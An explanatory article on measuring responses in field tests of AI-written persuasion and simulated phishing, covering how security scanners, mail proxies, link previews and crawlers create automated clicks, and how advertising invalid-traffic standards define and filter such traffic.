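# Separating human responses from automated traffic in field tests of AI persuasion

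## What a field test counts, and how software can be counted as a person

A field test of AI persuasion is an experiment in which researchers send persuasive messages, including some written by AI, to people's ordinary inboxes, feeds or browsers and count how many respond. The messages may ask for a donation, argue for a policy, or imitate phishing, which is fraudulent email meant to get the reader to open a link or give away a password. Most such tests compare the responses of people who receive AI-written messages with those of people who receive human-written ones.

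Field tests often count clicks on a link. Clicks are easy to collect, and a person's click is better evidence than their opinion about what they might do. But clicks are recorded by a web server, and its record doesn't show for certain whether a person or a program requested the page. For example, security software opens links in emails to check whether they are dangerous. If it opens more of the links in the AI-written messages, the test will show an advantage for AI that doesn't come from people's responses.

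### Recipients and arms

An invented test keeps the arithmetic simple. A large employer lets researchers send simulated phishing emails to 2,000 of its staff, the recipients. A computer draws lots and puts 1,000 of them in the AI arm, where a language model writes the messages, and 1,000 in the human arm, where a person writes them. (An arm is one of the groups to which an experiment assigns its recipients.)

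If the researchers had sent the AI messages to the sales department and the human messages to the lawyers, a difference in clicks could simply be a difference between salespeople and lawyers. Random assignment guards against this by making the arms alike, on average, in everything that was true of the recipients beforehand, including their jobs, how busy they are, how suspicious they are of email, and which security product protects their mailbox. Any later difference between the arms comes from chance or from something about the messages.

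### One message, from sending to log line

One recipient in the AI arm is an accounts clerk. Before sending any messages, the test software creates an identifier for her, such as k7f3q, and stores it with her name and arm. It then puts the identifier in the link in her message, giving her a personal tracking link that no other recipient gets. Commercial phishing simulations work the same way. KnowBe4, a company that sells them to employers, puts a unique link for each user into each email so that it can credit the click to that user.

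The employer's mail system accepts the message and places it in her inbox. At 9:14 she reads it and clicks. Her browser sends the researchers' server a request for the page behind the link, the server returns the page, and it adds a line to its log:

```
203.0.113.24 - - [12/May/2026:09:14:07 +0000] "GET /r/k7f3q HTTP/1.1" 200 5120 "-" "Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64)"
```

The line is made up, but its format is common, and Apache's *Log Files*, part of the manual for a widely used web server program, explains each field. The first field is the network address that sent the request. If the clerk's computer connects through a proxy (a machine that passes requests along for others), the server logs the proxy's address instead. Two hyphens follow, then the time to the second, then the request, which contains her identifier. The number 200 means that the server answered successfully,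 and 5120 is the size of the reply in bytes. The last two fields hold what the visiting program reported about itself, namely the page it came from, which is blank here, and its browser and operating system.

The two hyphens mark empty fields, the only ones in the line meant for a user's identity. The first is for a name supplied by the visitor's own machine, which Apache calls "highly unreliable" and advises almost everyone to ignore. The second is for the name under which a visitor has logged in with a password, and a page that anyone can open from an email doesn't require one.

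The test software finds k7f3q in the log, looks it up in its own list, and marks the clerk as having clicked. The log doesn't contain her name and shows only that something requested her link. The assumption that she made the request is built into the software, and it is usually reasonable.

Suppliers of phishing simulations are fairly open about this. According to *How does a user's account register a click?*, a help page from the email security company Vircom, a click registers when a GET request, the ordinary HTTP request for a web page, reaches the link. *Proofpoint*, Excel Micro's support note on the security firm Proofpoint's phishing tool, describes the same mechanism and adds that it makes the emails sensitive to security systems that open the link in an isolated computer.

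The server is working as intended. HTTP does not distinguish between a person using a browser and a program collecting pages unattended. It defines GET as a request that should change nothing of consequence on the server, partly so that programs can fetch pages freely. A field test counts that same request as evidence that a message persuaded someone.

The same log line could therefore have come about in other ways. The clerk might have deleted the message unread after a security product had already visited the link. That visit would be an automated click, meaning a logged visit to a recipient's link made by software rather than by the recipient. KnowBe4 classes automated clicks as "false positives", a category that also includes some clicks made by people. For example, if the clerk thinks the email is odd and forwards it to a colleague, who clicks, the system records the click as the clerk's.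 Gophish, another phishing-simulation tool, does the same. SpecterOps' *Go Phishing (and Reporting)* (2019) explains that Gophish records both the recipient's repeat visits and clicks on forwarded copies under the original recipient's identifier. Better detection of software would not remove the colleague's click, because a person made it.

The log can also undercount human responses. If the employer's network blocks the page after the clerk clicks, the request may never reach the server, and the log will show no response from her.

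### Click rate and uplift

When the invented test closes, the researchers have these totals.

| | AI arm | Human arm |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Messages delivered | 960 | 800 |
| Visits logged | 210 | 130 |
| Recipients with at least one visit | 120 | 80 |
| Click rate, of messages sent | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Click rate, of messages delivered | 12.5% | 10.0% |

Some links received several visits, so there are more visits than visitors. Marketing platforms distinguish total clicks from unique clicks for this reason. In Marigold's *Recipient Activity*, documentation for one such platform, a person who clicks the same link three times produces three clicks but one unique click. The click rate here also counts each person once, as the share of recipients for whom the server logged at least one visit to their personal link. A single automated visit therefore makes a recipient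 who ignored the message count as having clicked, but automated visits to the link of someone who did click don't change the rate, however many there are.

A share also depends on its denominator. The AI arm's share is 12.0% if we divide by messages sent and 12.5% if we divide by messages delivered, meaning those the receiving mail system accepted.

Uplift is the difference in human response between the AI arm and a comparison arm. If h(AI) and h(human) are the true shares of recipients who responded themselves, then

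uplift = h(AI) − h(human).

Researchers don't observe those two shares directly, so they estimate the uplift as the difference between the logged click rates, 12.0 − 8.0 = 4.0 percentage points of messages sent. The ratio of the two rates is 1.5. With arms of this size, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, since a 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 6.6 points. That interval accounts only for chance variation, so it would be exactly as wide if programs had made half the visits.

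In AI evaluation more broadly, "uplift" most often means a change in what people can do once they have access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends replacing the loose label "human uplift study" with a description that names the AI system, the human outcome, the population and the comparison. For the invented test, that would be the effect of one language model's messages on clicking, among one employer's staff, compared with messages from one human writer. This description makes it obvious that the uplift for the same AI would have been larger if the human writer had been less skilled.

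### Why evaluators want field data at all

A log line proves little. Much of the evaluation of AI persuasion instead asks people directly, in a laboratory or, more often now, an online survey. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes one such procedure. Participants state a belief on a scale from 0 to 100, then either discuss the topic with a model for at least five exchanges or, in the control condition, read slanted information cards. They then state the belief again and decide whether to commit to an action, which in one task involves money. The study concerns manipulation, which it defines as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason.

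The results of such tests also have practical uses. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind tracks harmful manipulation as a capability that could lead to severe harm. King also warns that behaviour in the controlled study does "not necessarily predict real-world behaviors", and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off that an online study of this kind is necessarily removed from real-world settings.

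In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked working adults to rate how convincing simulated emails were and to say what they would do with each one. The participants knew that every message was fake phishing. The researchers therefore call their measure "click intention" and distinguish it from observed clicking, which a survey cannot measure. They had a good reason not to run a field version, since it would have meant sending deceptive messages that named real coworkers and shared projects into real workplaces.

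Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, give reasons why laboratory results could either overstate or understate political persuasion by chatbots in ordinary use. A survey experiment measures how persuasive a chatbot is once a persuasive conversation is under way. In ordinary use, few people bring up any given political topic, and a chatbot that keeps raising one risks detection, which would make the laboratory figure too high. The figure could also be too low, because people use the same chatbot for months, may come to trust it, and could hear its arguments many times, unlike in a single conversation with an unfamiliar system. Velez and colleagues conclude that evaluations should measure how often persuasive content reaches people as well as how well it works when it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*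 adds other reasons why manipulation may be harder outside the laboratory: getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, people have more to lose by being wrong, and they may hear competing views. It calls for more research under realistic conditions but notes that ethical concerns make such research difficult.

Another reason to run field tests is that they measure behaviour. Research in other areas has found that effects on attitudes and effects on actions do not always correspond, which is why *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) argues for measuring both. An email test records an action where it would normally happen. Unlike in a laboratory study, however, the researchers have no recruited participants answering questions, so they have to rely on the log.

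### From more clicks to a more persuasive AI

The natural reading of the 4.0-point gap in the invented test, that the AI wrote more persuasive messages than the human did, depends on five premises.

1. Each counted click was the recipient's own.
2. Automated clicks were equally common in all arms.
3. Filtering removed automated clicks without favouring an arm.
4. All arms used the same denominator.
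5. The click stands for the outcome that matters.

Each of these assumptions needs its own test, because evidence for one is seldom evidence for another. If every counted click was the recipient's own, it no longer matters how software treated the two arms, though a filter could still have removed genuine clicks. A log can rarely show that every counted click came from the recipient, so the argument usually rests on a claim that the errors affected both arms equally.

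Random assignment spreads security products fairly across the arms, but it doesn't guarantee that software will visit both arms equally, because those products react to messages and the messages differ. The AI's emails may be inspected more because they contain more links, say, or come from a newer sending address. If software visited both arms equally, both click rates would be too high, but the gap in percentage points would be roughly right. If software accounted for 40 of the AI arm's 120 clickers and none of the human arm's, the AI would have no advantage once those clicks were removed.

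Researchers who suspect automated clicks usually try to delete them, for instance by discarding any visit within a few seconds of delivery. A rule like this misses some automated clicks and discards some from people who click quickly. These errors are tolerable if they occur to the same degree in each arm. But people may well click a more persuasive message faster, in which case the rule discards more genuine clicks from the better message.

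The choice of denominator changes the size of the AI arm's lead in the totals above. The lead is 4.0 points when calculated from messages sent, but 2.5 points when calculated from messages delivered, because the mail system rejected 200 of the human writer's emails and only 40 of the AI's. Both measures are legitimate. The first covers the whole attempt, and the second covers only the messages that got through. Comparing 12.5% of the AI arm's delivered messages with 8.0% of the human arm's sent messages gives a lead of 4.5 points, which is invalid because the denominators differ.

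Even a perfect log would show only that someone clicked, not that an attacker got the password or a campaign got the donation or vote it wanted. A click may not even show that the message convinced anyone, because some people open a suspicious link to see what it is before they report it. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, participants could choose to investigate a message instead of opening its link, whereas a server log records a click even when an employee opens the link to investigate.

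## The software that opens messages and follows links

The accounts clerk's link may receive several visits in a day, perhaps only one of them hers. The server log extract below is invented and leaves out most fields. The notes on the right explain each line and would not appear in a real log.

```
09:02:11  GET /r/k7f3q       security scan before delivery
09:14:07  GET /r/k7f3q       the clerk
09:14:09  GET /r/k7f3q       background scan after her click
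12:31:40  GET /o/k7f3q.gif   image loaded by the mail app on her phone
15:20:18  GET /r/k7f3q       scan after she reports the message
```

The test software would record from these lines that she opened the message and clicked the link, which is correct. But if she had reported the message without clicking, the 9:02 and 15:20 visits would still be in the log, and the software would still mark her as having clicked.

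### Scans before delivery

A company's mail server checks each message before putting it in the recipient's inbox. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues describe the usual order of these checks in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*. The server first checks where the message came from and whether anyone altered it on the way, then scans the attachments, then checks the links. It can look a link up in a list of dangerous addresses or open it in an isolated environment. Only opening the link sends a request to the server used in the field test, which logs it as a click.

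Microsoft's business email security both opens messages and follows links. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Safe Links feature compares the links in incoming mail with known malicious ones before delivery. The recommended setting delays delivery until the scan finishes. A separate step, called URL detonation, loads the link in a sandbox, an isolated computer where security software opens links or files and monitors what they do. Detonation happens at delivery, and only if an earlier filter found the message or link suspicious, but Microsoft sandboxes all files that links lead to.

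Microsoft lists, among the earlier filters, machine-learning models that process a message's header, body and links, and others that use its structure and how often certain words occur. In a field test, AI and human writers will differ in these respects, so the wording of a message can affect whether software visits its link. Microsoft's documentation doesn't include the size of that effect.

For *PhishPrint*, Acharya and Vadrevu (2021) created thousands of web addresses that nobody else knew, all leading to harmless pages, and submitted them to 23 security scanning services from January to March 2020. The scanner that Microsoft ran for Outlook email received 840 of the links and visited 672 of them (80%), with a median delay of 18 seconds before the first visit. It made 676 visits in all, so it almost never returned to a link. In a field test, a visit like this would be logged as one click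 at about the time of delivery. The links were brand new, like those in a phishing test, but the rate is from 2020 and may well be different now.

Other companies' products probably behave similarly. The mailing platform magnews names Proofpoint, Forcepoint and Barracuda as possible sources of automated clicks, and says the visits occur either before the recipient opens the message or immediately after delivery. In a forum post titled *10X + Inflated click rate over the past 2 weeks*, the marketer emiliac (2021) reported a click rate of over 2%, up from 0.2% in February, with three clicks in a row just before each email was delivered. This is one user's account, and nobody in the thread established the cause.

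The sender's history can affect automated clicks as much as the text does. *What are email click bots?*, an article by the newsletter company rasa.io, describes a client that switched to a new sending domain. Its automated clicks rose from around 10,000 per mailing to a peak of 90,000, then returned to their old level after about two weeks. rasa.io attributes the drop to the new domain's improved reputation with Microsoft's filters. This is a single case, and the counts depend on rasa.io's own method of telling automated clicks from human ones. Still, researchers often register a new domain for a phishing test, and they could easily give one arm a newer domain than the other.

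Scans before delivery can also register as opens. In November 2022, Zhuo, Biddle and colleagues sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,639 addresses at a large organisation (*What You See is Not What You Get*, 2023). They found that the mail system had generated some opens and clicks before the messages reached anyone's inbox, and they removed these before analysis.

A scan before delivery usually counts as a click but not as a submitted form. In a 2017 standard for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Levine explains that anti-spam software often fetches every address in a message's headers, and that the sender has no mechanical way to tell these requests from a user's. If the link alone were enough to unsubscribe someone, the software would remove people from mailing lists by accident. Many unsubscribe links therefore lead to a page with a confirmation button, which automated systems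 will not press.

### Checks at the moment of clicking, and afterwards

Many security products also check a link when someone clicks it, since an attacker can make a harmless page dangerous after the message is delivered. Safe Links replaces the address in the message with one on Microsoft's servers, so the clerk's click goes to Microsoft first. If the original address is not on the list of malicious addresses, Microsoft redirects her browser to the researchers' page, and the log shows a genuine click.

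A recipient's click can also trigger an automated one. When someone clicks a link with no established reputation, Microsoft opens it in a sandbox in the background. A personal tracking link created that morning is unlikely to have a reputation, so a sandbox visit may follow the recipient's own. This doesn't change the click rate, but it would mislead researchers who treated a second visit as a sign of interest.

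Like a network block, the check can also hide a human response, because the clerk sees only a warning page if Microsoft has listed the address as malicious. If this happened to one arm's domain halfway through a test, that arm would lose its later clicks.

Employers can switch off link rewriting. Safe Links still scans links before delivery, and supported versions of Outlook query Microsoft about a link when the user clicks it. That query adds nothing to the researchers' log.

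Security companies also revise their verdicts after delivery. Microsoft's "zero-hour auto purge" removes messages from mailboxes if the company later classes them as malicious or as spam. In Teams, its workplace chat program, Microsoft can add a warning to a message up to about 48 hours after delivery if a link's reputation changes. A new verdict can come from an updated list, without a new visit to the link. But anyone who hasn't read a message before the purge loses the chance to respond.

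The evidence that software revisits links after delivery comes from vendors. Suped's *Do email security software solutions click hyperlinks in emails?* lists post-delivery protection tools among the products that open links. KnowBe4 warns that submitting a link to VirusTotal, which passes it to many security companies' scanners, can produce visits spread over several hours. Neither company reports how often this happens.

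### Opens without a reader

Email has no reliable way to report that someone has read a message, so senders include a tracking pixel, a tiny image with its own identifier, and count an open when something downloads it. In the invented log, the request for k7f3q.gif is such a download.

Many mail services now download images for the recipient through a proxy, which hides the recipient's network address from the sender. Zhuo and colleagues write that intermediate servers at services such as Gmail and Apple Mail can generate events that no user caused.

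Apple goes further with Mail Privacy Protection, which it introduced in September 2021. According to Apple's *Mail Privacy Protection & Privacy* (2025), the Mail app by default fetches images and other remote content itself, even if the user never opens the message. The request passes through two relays run by different organisations, so that neither organisation has both the user's network address and the content. The sender's log therefore shows an open from a relay, whether or not anyone read the message.

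Sources disagree about when this download happens. Apple's *Change Privacy settings in Mail on Mac* says it happens when a message is received. Grepular's *Apple's "Protect Mail Activity" Doesn't Work* reports tests on two iPhones in which nothing was downloaded, even after hours, until the user opened the Mail app and the message appeared in the list. If Grepular is right, an open from an iPhone shows that someone looked at their inbox, which is more than Apple's description implies, but not that they read the message.

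Email opens have become a poor measure. All of Us, a large American health research programme, sends its participants summaries of research findings. *Engagement with health research summaries via digital communication to All of Us participants* reports that the programme's researchers made the click rate their main measure from 2022, because Apple's change could record an email as opened when it wasn't. They considered it a loss to stop relying on the open rate, since many people read a short summary and have no reason to click.

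Apple describes a feature that loads remote content such as images. The description doesn't mention following links, so the feature should add opens to the log but not clicks. The log can also undercount opens, because a recipient whose mail program blocks images can read the whole message without registering one.

### Chat previews, device software and the report button

Once a message is in the inbox, what the recipient does with it can bring in more software. The clerk might paste the link into a chat and ask a colleague whether it looks genuine. Many chat apps then fetch the page to show a preview. Acharya and Vadrevu found that Slack and Facebook Messenger both requested their test links, and that both identified themselves openly in the request. KnowBe4 adds the preview functions built into mobile operating systems. Because the link still contains k7f3q, the test software records a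 click by the clerk, who was being careful. (AI assistants that open links for their users are a harder case, since a person may have asked for the visit.)

Security software on the recipient's own device is another source. KnowBe4 lists antivirus programs, other endpoint security tools (software that protects an individual computer or phone), and the systems companies use to manage employees' phones. Some of these tools analyse the link on the device, so the request can come from the same network address as the clerk's browser. Others send the link to the security company's servers, which may be in another country. Both kinds of request register as clicks. Their timing depends on the product, and vendors describe these visits without measuring them.

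Reporting a message can also trigger a scan. Microsoft's email programs have a button that sends a suspicious message to Microsoft for analysis. KnowBe4 tells customers to have staff report simulated phishing with KnowBe4's own button rather than the mail server's or another company's, because the wrong button can produce false clicks. These clicks occur when the recipient reports the message, which may be hours after delivery.

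Reporting a suspicious email can lead software to load its links. Boulila and colleagues studied five companies that together receive over 60 million emails a month. Staff reported about 14,000 messages a month as suspicious, or 0.03% of those delivered. Over ten months, expert analysts confirmed 1,551 of the reported messages as malicious, and the researchers' system extracted the links from these and loaded the pages in a sandbox. If a simulated phishing email went through the same process, the test would attribute a click to someone who had recognised the email as phishing.

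This error could bias the results against the AI arm or in its favour. If people recognise the human writer's emails as deceptive more often, they will report them more often. The scans triggered by those reports will add clicks to the human writer's arm, making the measured advantage for AI too small.

### Crawlers that find the address later

Security companies share what they find. Once a link is in a threat feed, a stream of suspicious addresses that companies exchange or sell, crawlers belonging to organisations with no connection to the recipient may visit it. (A crawler is a program that visits web pages in bulk.)

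Acharya and Vadrevu could trace how services shared links because they submitted each link to only one service. Eight of the 23 services passed links on to VirusTotal. Two of them passed on nearly everything, while PhishTank, a public database of phishing sites, passed on 259 of 840. VirusTotal received 2,483 of the links, and more than 80 scanners had access to them there. Crawlers visited 2,465 of these links a total of 232,875 times, an average of 94 visits per link. For half of the links, the first visit came within about four minutes.

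A threat feed can carry the whole link, including the recipient's identifier. A single report by the clerk could therefore put dozens of lines under her name in the log, though they would add only one false clicker to the click rate.

Crawlers can also find a website without seeing the message. A site needs a digital certificate to offer an encrypted connection, and public logs list nearly every new certificate along with the site's name. In *Uninvited Guests*, Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis tested how many programs watch these logs. Between November 2021 and January 2022 they obtained 4,657 certificates for site names that nobody could have guessed and advertised them nowhere else. The sites received 1.5 million requests from 31,898 network addresses. The first request came after 5.9 minutes on average, and sometimes after as little as 12 seconds.

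Crawlers that find a site through its certificate do little to distort a click rate. The certificate reveals the site's name but not its personal links, such as k7f3q, so the crawler doesn't have them. Over 96% of the visiting addresses requested the site's home page. The test software would not match these requests to any recipient, but researchers who count every visit to their site would include them.

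Kondracki and colleagues also counted the crawlers' POST requests, which browsers usually use to send data when someone submits a login form. Only 4,555 of the 1.5 million requests, or about 0.3%, were POST requests. The researchers suggest that the number may have been so low because their pages contained no form. Boulila and colleagues report that some security crawlers simulate a user's actions on a page, so a test with a realistic login page could receive more automated submissions than this figure implies.

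### How common automated clicks are

Acharya and Vadrevu measured how often scanners visited links that the researchers had sent them. A field test instead needs the share of logged clicks in ordinary mail that come from software, and the available figures for that share come from vendors.

The largest data set is in *Bot clicks in 2026* by GlueLetter, which sells analytics to newsletter publishers. GlueLetter examined 105 million clicks on newsletter links from January to May 2026 and classed 56% of them as automated. The automated share varied greatly between types of address.

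| Recipient's address | Share of clicks classed as automated |
|---|---|
| yahoo.com | 5.8% |
| gmail.com | 7.0% |
| outlook.com | 28.3% |
| .com addresses not listed separately | 77.1% |
| .edu | 79.7% |
| .gov | 84.8% |
| .org | 92.7% |

GlueLetter's detection method is proprietary, and the company sells filtering for automated clicks, so it has a commercial interest in high figures. Another, undated edition of the analysis gives lower ones, with 36.5% of clicks classed as automated overall and under 2% at Gmail and Yahoo. The method, the publishers or the scanners may have changed between editions. The ranking is more believable than the exact percentages, since magnews also reports that automated clicks are more common in business audiences.

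Even if the percentages are right, they don't apply to the click rate in a phishing test. They are shares of clicks, and a newsletter can contain many links. Suppose one subscriber's scanner opens all 20 links in a newsletter, while another subscriber clicks one. Software has made 20 of the 21 clicks, or 95%, but it accounts for only one of the two subscribers who appear to have clicked. A phishing email often has a single link, so the automated share of its clicks could be much lower.

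The figures suggest that the number of automated clicks depends heavily on who receives the messages. A test sent to Gmail addresses probably gets few of them. The same test at a government agency or a university could get more automated clicks than human ones.

### One setting for a whole organisation

Employees seldom choose their own email security. In Microsoft's product, an administrator writes policies that apply to particular users, to groups or to everyone with an address at a given domain. If the administrator does nothing, a built-in policy covers all recipients once the organisation has one licence. *Safe Links*, the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance on configuring the same product, also describes policies for a whole organisation or for individual recipients. An exemption from scanning, called allowlisting, can apply to everyone at once too.

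As a result, automated clicks come in blocks. Suppose the 2,000 recipients in the invented test worked for 20 employers, 100 at each, and one employer's gateway opened every link. All 100 of its staff would appear to have clicked. If the researchers had assigned whole employers to arms, those 100 would all be in the same arm of 1,000 and could raise its click rate by up to 10 percentage points, more than twice the 4.0-point gap in the original test. If they had instead assigned people individually within each employer, about 50 would be in each arm, and the gap would hardly change.

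Individual assignment works here because the gateway treats every message alike. In the original test, with a single employer, a gateway that opened every link would produce a click rate of 100% in both arms, which the researchers would notice immediately. A gateway that opens only suspicious links is a bigger problem, because one decision can apply to many messages. When Microsoft's filters find a suspicious attachment, for example, they pause the whole campaign of similar messages while a sandbox tests the file. The AI arm's 1,000 emails may share a sending domain and a style, so one decision about either could lead software to open hundreds of links in that arm and very few in the other. For learning how the gateway treats each writer's emails, such a test has closer to two observations than 2,000.

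## Invalid traffic: what advertising standards define and require

Advertisers had to deal with automated clicks long before researchers did, because they were paying for them. Newspapers could charge for ads based on audited circulation, but online advertisers usually pay for events, such as each display of an ad (an impression) or each click on it. The trade publication PPC Land notes that these events cost almost nothing to fake, and that advertisers pay full price for the fakes unless they are filtered out. In December 2014, an American advertisers' association and the bot-detection company White Ops studied 5.5 billion impressions and projected that bots would cost advertisers $6.3 billion in 2015. Buyers and sellers needed to agree on which events not to charge for.

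The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020) sets out the American industry's agreement. The Media Rating Council (MRC), founded in 1963, is a non-profit association of media companies, advertisers and agencies. It writes standards for measuring audiences and accredits companies that pass an audit against them.

The MRC defines invalid traffic as activity that fails certain quality or completeness criteria, or that otherwise "does not represent legitimate traffic that should be included in measurement counts". The definition covers impressions, clicks and later outcomes. It is nearly circular, since legitimate traffic is whatever should be counted, so in practice the examples in the standard matter more than the definition.

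### General and sophisticated invalid traffic

The standard divides invalid traffic into two classes. Measurers can identify general invalid traffic (GIVT) with lists or other standardised checks. Sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) is harder to detect and requires methods such as advanced analytics, evidence from several sources or substantial human review. The table groups the main examples.

| | General (GIVT) | Sophisticated (SIVT) |
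|---|---|---|
| Programs | Known crawlers and bots; programs that don't identify themselves as a browser; browsers that cannot display images | Crawlers posing as people; emulators and testing tools; infected or hijacked devices |
| Network | Data-centre addresses known to send invalid traffic | Proxies that exist to manipulate counts or pass on invalid traffic |
| People | No example given | Click farms; accidental clicks; people tricked into clicking |
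| Events | Pages that a browser fetched in advance and nobody opened; activity that is too fast or repetitive | Falsified clicks, views, locations or purchases |
| Ads and sites | Ads delivered at an invisible size | Hidden or stacked ads; sites and apps posing as others; pirated content |

The classes differ in how hard the traffic is to detect, not in how much harm it does. A crawler that identifies itself is general invalid traffic, but it counts as sophisticated if it poses as Chrome. The MRC expects some activity to move into the general class as industry bodies add it to shared lists. In an email test, Slack's link preview would be general because it identifies itself. A sandbox that identifies itself as an ordinary browser would probably be sophisticated.

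The sophisticated class includes invalid traffic that comes from the same device as valid traffic. The MRC requires measurers to remove the invalid part while trying to keep the device owner's own activity. Much the same problem arises in email tests when the accounts clerk's antivirus program opens a link from the same network address as her browser.

Invalid traffic can be human as well as automated. Click farms employ people, and the MRC also counts a click as invalid if someone tricked the user into making it. A simulated phishing email is meant to trick people into clicking, so researchers who adopted the advertising categories unchanged would discard the responses they had set out to measure.

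The Media Rating Council (MRC) also avoids calling invalid traffic "fraud". Its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that fraud is a legal term implying intent, which a measurer cannot always establish, and that not all invalid traffic is fraudulent. A program that archives web pages isn't trying to cheat anyone, but an advertiser still shouldn't count it as a reader. Likewise, a link scanner in a phishing test isn't trying to deceive anyone, but its clicks shouldn't be counted as human responses.

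Under the MRC standard, companies also may not call the traffic that remains after filtering "human", on the grounds that general filtering misses sophisticated invalid traffic, sophisticated filtering makes errors, and neither includes a way to verify that a person was present. Researchers who label their filtered total "human clicks" are making a claim that the MRC doesn't allow from the companies it audits.

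### The shared lists

General filtering relies on lists so that different companies will remove roughly the same traffic. The best known, the International Spiders and Bots List from the trade group IAB Tech Lab, consists of two text files, one of valid browsers and one of known robots. A company measuring traffic first keeps the visits whose reported program matches a valid browser, then removes any that match a known robot. The list therefore works only on programs that identify themselves accurately.

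Another list, from the industry's Trustworthy Accountability Group, contains data-centre addresses that should produce no human traffic. It leaves out addresses that people and programs share. The MRC also requires filtering invalid traffic from the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but exempts legitimate users whose connections pass through them. The exception matters for tests on employees, who may browse through a company proxy or a virtual desktop in a data centre.

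### How the rules changed between 2015 and 2026

The first version of the standard introduced the two classes of invalid traffic. *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, 2024) dates that version to 27 October 2015, but the change log in the 2020 edition gives 31 October.

The June 2020 edition added rules on data centres and on browsers that cannot display images, and required companies to report how often they lacked the information to judge a visit. Filtering for sophisticated invalid traffic remained optional for most counts but became a formal requirement for measuring audiences and for crediting outcomes, such as purchases, to particular ads. Companies that were already accredited had a year to comply.

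The MRC's next update, published on 24 April 2024, requires companies that detect sophisticated invalid traffic to report the invalid percentage for each property (an individual website or app) that has enough activity. Some properties receive mostly invalid traffic. The 2020 rules did not allow measurers to discard a valid visit merely because it came from such a property, but an advertiser might still want to avoid it. Researchers running an email test could similarly report results by employer or mail provider, since automated clicks tend to cluster at particular employers and providers.

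Browsers and privacy laws increasingly limit access to network addresses and other details that filters depend on, so the 2024 update also requires measurers to assess at least once a year how much this weakens their detection. Under the 2020 rules, missing information alone doesn't make a visit invalid, and the measurer should treat the visit as unknown.

The most recent document, the Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (8 July 2026), mainly explains how existing rules apply to companies that use AI in their measurements. It also lists problems that still need standards, including crawlers that don't identify themselves, software that imitates human behaviour more closely, and AI agents that view pages with some human involvement. The MRC plans to issue new standards in phases until early 2027.

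### What a measurer must do

An accredited company must remove known general invalid traffic from its reported counts. It must do this after the ad has appeared, even if someone tried to block bots beforehand. If it discovers a new kind of invalid traffic, it must check at least the previous 14 days of data, where it still has them, and tell customers about any material error in earlier reports.

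The Media Rating Council also requires the company to have written procedures detailed enough for another employee to carry out, and evidence to support each filtering rule. Changes to the rules must be authorised, tested and approved before they take effect. The company must also analyse its false positives (valid traffic it removed) and false negatives (invalid traffic it missed).

Reports to customers must show the count before and after filtering. The "gross" figure is unfiltered, and the "net" figure leaves out general invalid traffic. If the company also filters out sophisticated invalid traffic, it reports a "total net" figure as well.

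Reports must also include the decision rate, which is the share of events that the company had enough information to judge. In the MRC's example, a company measures 100 impressions and can judge 85 of them, so the decision rate is 85%. The other 15 are unknown, and the company may not assume they are valid or invalid. Without this rule, a company could make its traffic look cleaner by collecting less information about it.

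Independent accountants audit the company every year. They inspect code, test controls and run test activity through the live systems. The company pays for the audit, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Any digital accreditation requires general filtering. A company can seek separate accreditation for detecting sophisticated invalid traffic.

### The 2025 dispute over ads shown to known bots

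When someone opens a web page, software often auctions the ad space in a fraction of a second. Companies such as DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science (IAS) and HUMAN Security sell bot detection. They can warn buyers before the auction that a visitor looks like a bot, or remove the impression from the count after the ad has appeared. The dispute was largely about which of these two stages accreditation covers.

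It began on 28 March 2025 with Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*. Adalytics, an advertising analytics company, avoided the problem of identifying bots by starting with records that it knew came from bots. It used three sources:

- HTTP Archive, a research crawler that identifies itself, runs from Google's data centres and has been on the industry list since 2013
- a commercial crawler, which Adalytics didn't name, that visits about seven million websites a month and presents itself as an ordinary browser
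- urlscan.io, a security service that opens suspicious links and records what happens, often without identifying itself as a bot

These records spanned at least five years and contained ads from thousands of brands, including the US Navy. Code in some of the Navy's ads referred to a charge for DoubleVerify's bot avoidance service. Many of the ads passed through trading platforms that had publicly announced partnerships with HUMAN to keep out bots. Data from some advertisers suggested that they had paid for ads shown to bots.

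Adalytics also examined the verdicts of a tool that IAS provides to publishers. The tool labelled HTTP Archive's visits as valid 17% of the time, even though that crawler identifies itself. It labelled urlscan.io's visits as valid 77% of the time in a sample covering more than 1,200 websites from 2019 to 2024. Sometimes the verdicts conflicted within a single visit. When urlscan.io opened one Swiss news page, the tool returned 40 "invalid" verdicts and 17 "valid" ones.

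The urlscan.io result is the most relevant to phishing tests because urlscan.io is a link scanner. A commercial detection tool missed about three-quarters of urlscan.io's visits. The records contained no human visitors, so they provide no measure of how often the tool would have wrongly rejected a person. Adalytics made no claim about how common the problem was or who was at fault, noting that a detection company might correctly identify a bot and another company might still show it an ad.

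The Media Rating Council responded on 11 April 2025, mainly to point out that its standard requires filtering after an ad appears but doesn't require blocking the ad beforehand. It also advises caution about blocking, because bot operators can learn from each refusal how to get past the filter. An ad shown to a bot therefore doesn't breach the standard if the measurer later removes it from the count.

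The MRC added that DoubleVerify and HUMAN supply lists and verdicts but don't decide whether an ad appears, because the trading platforms choose how to use that information. All three companies were accredited for certain kinds of filtering after an ad appears, but only DoubleVerify and HUMAN were accredited for detection before the auction. The IAS publisher tool had no accreditation.

The MRC was confident that companies catch HTTP Archive's bot, because its audits test whether they apply the industry list, but it had not checked the individual cases that Adalytics published. It could not say that companies had caught all traffic that hides its nature, and wrote that a material amount of sophisticated invalid traffic "very likely" goes undetected. It also pointed out that Adalytics competes with some of the companies it writes about and has no MRC accreditation, but accepted that Adalytics's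 reports had encouraged more rigour and transparency.

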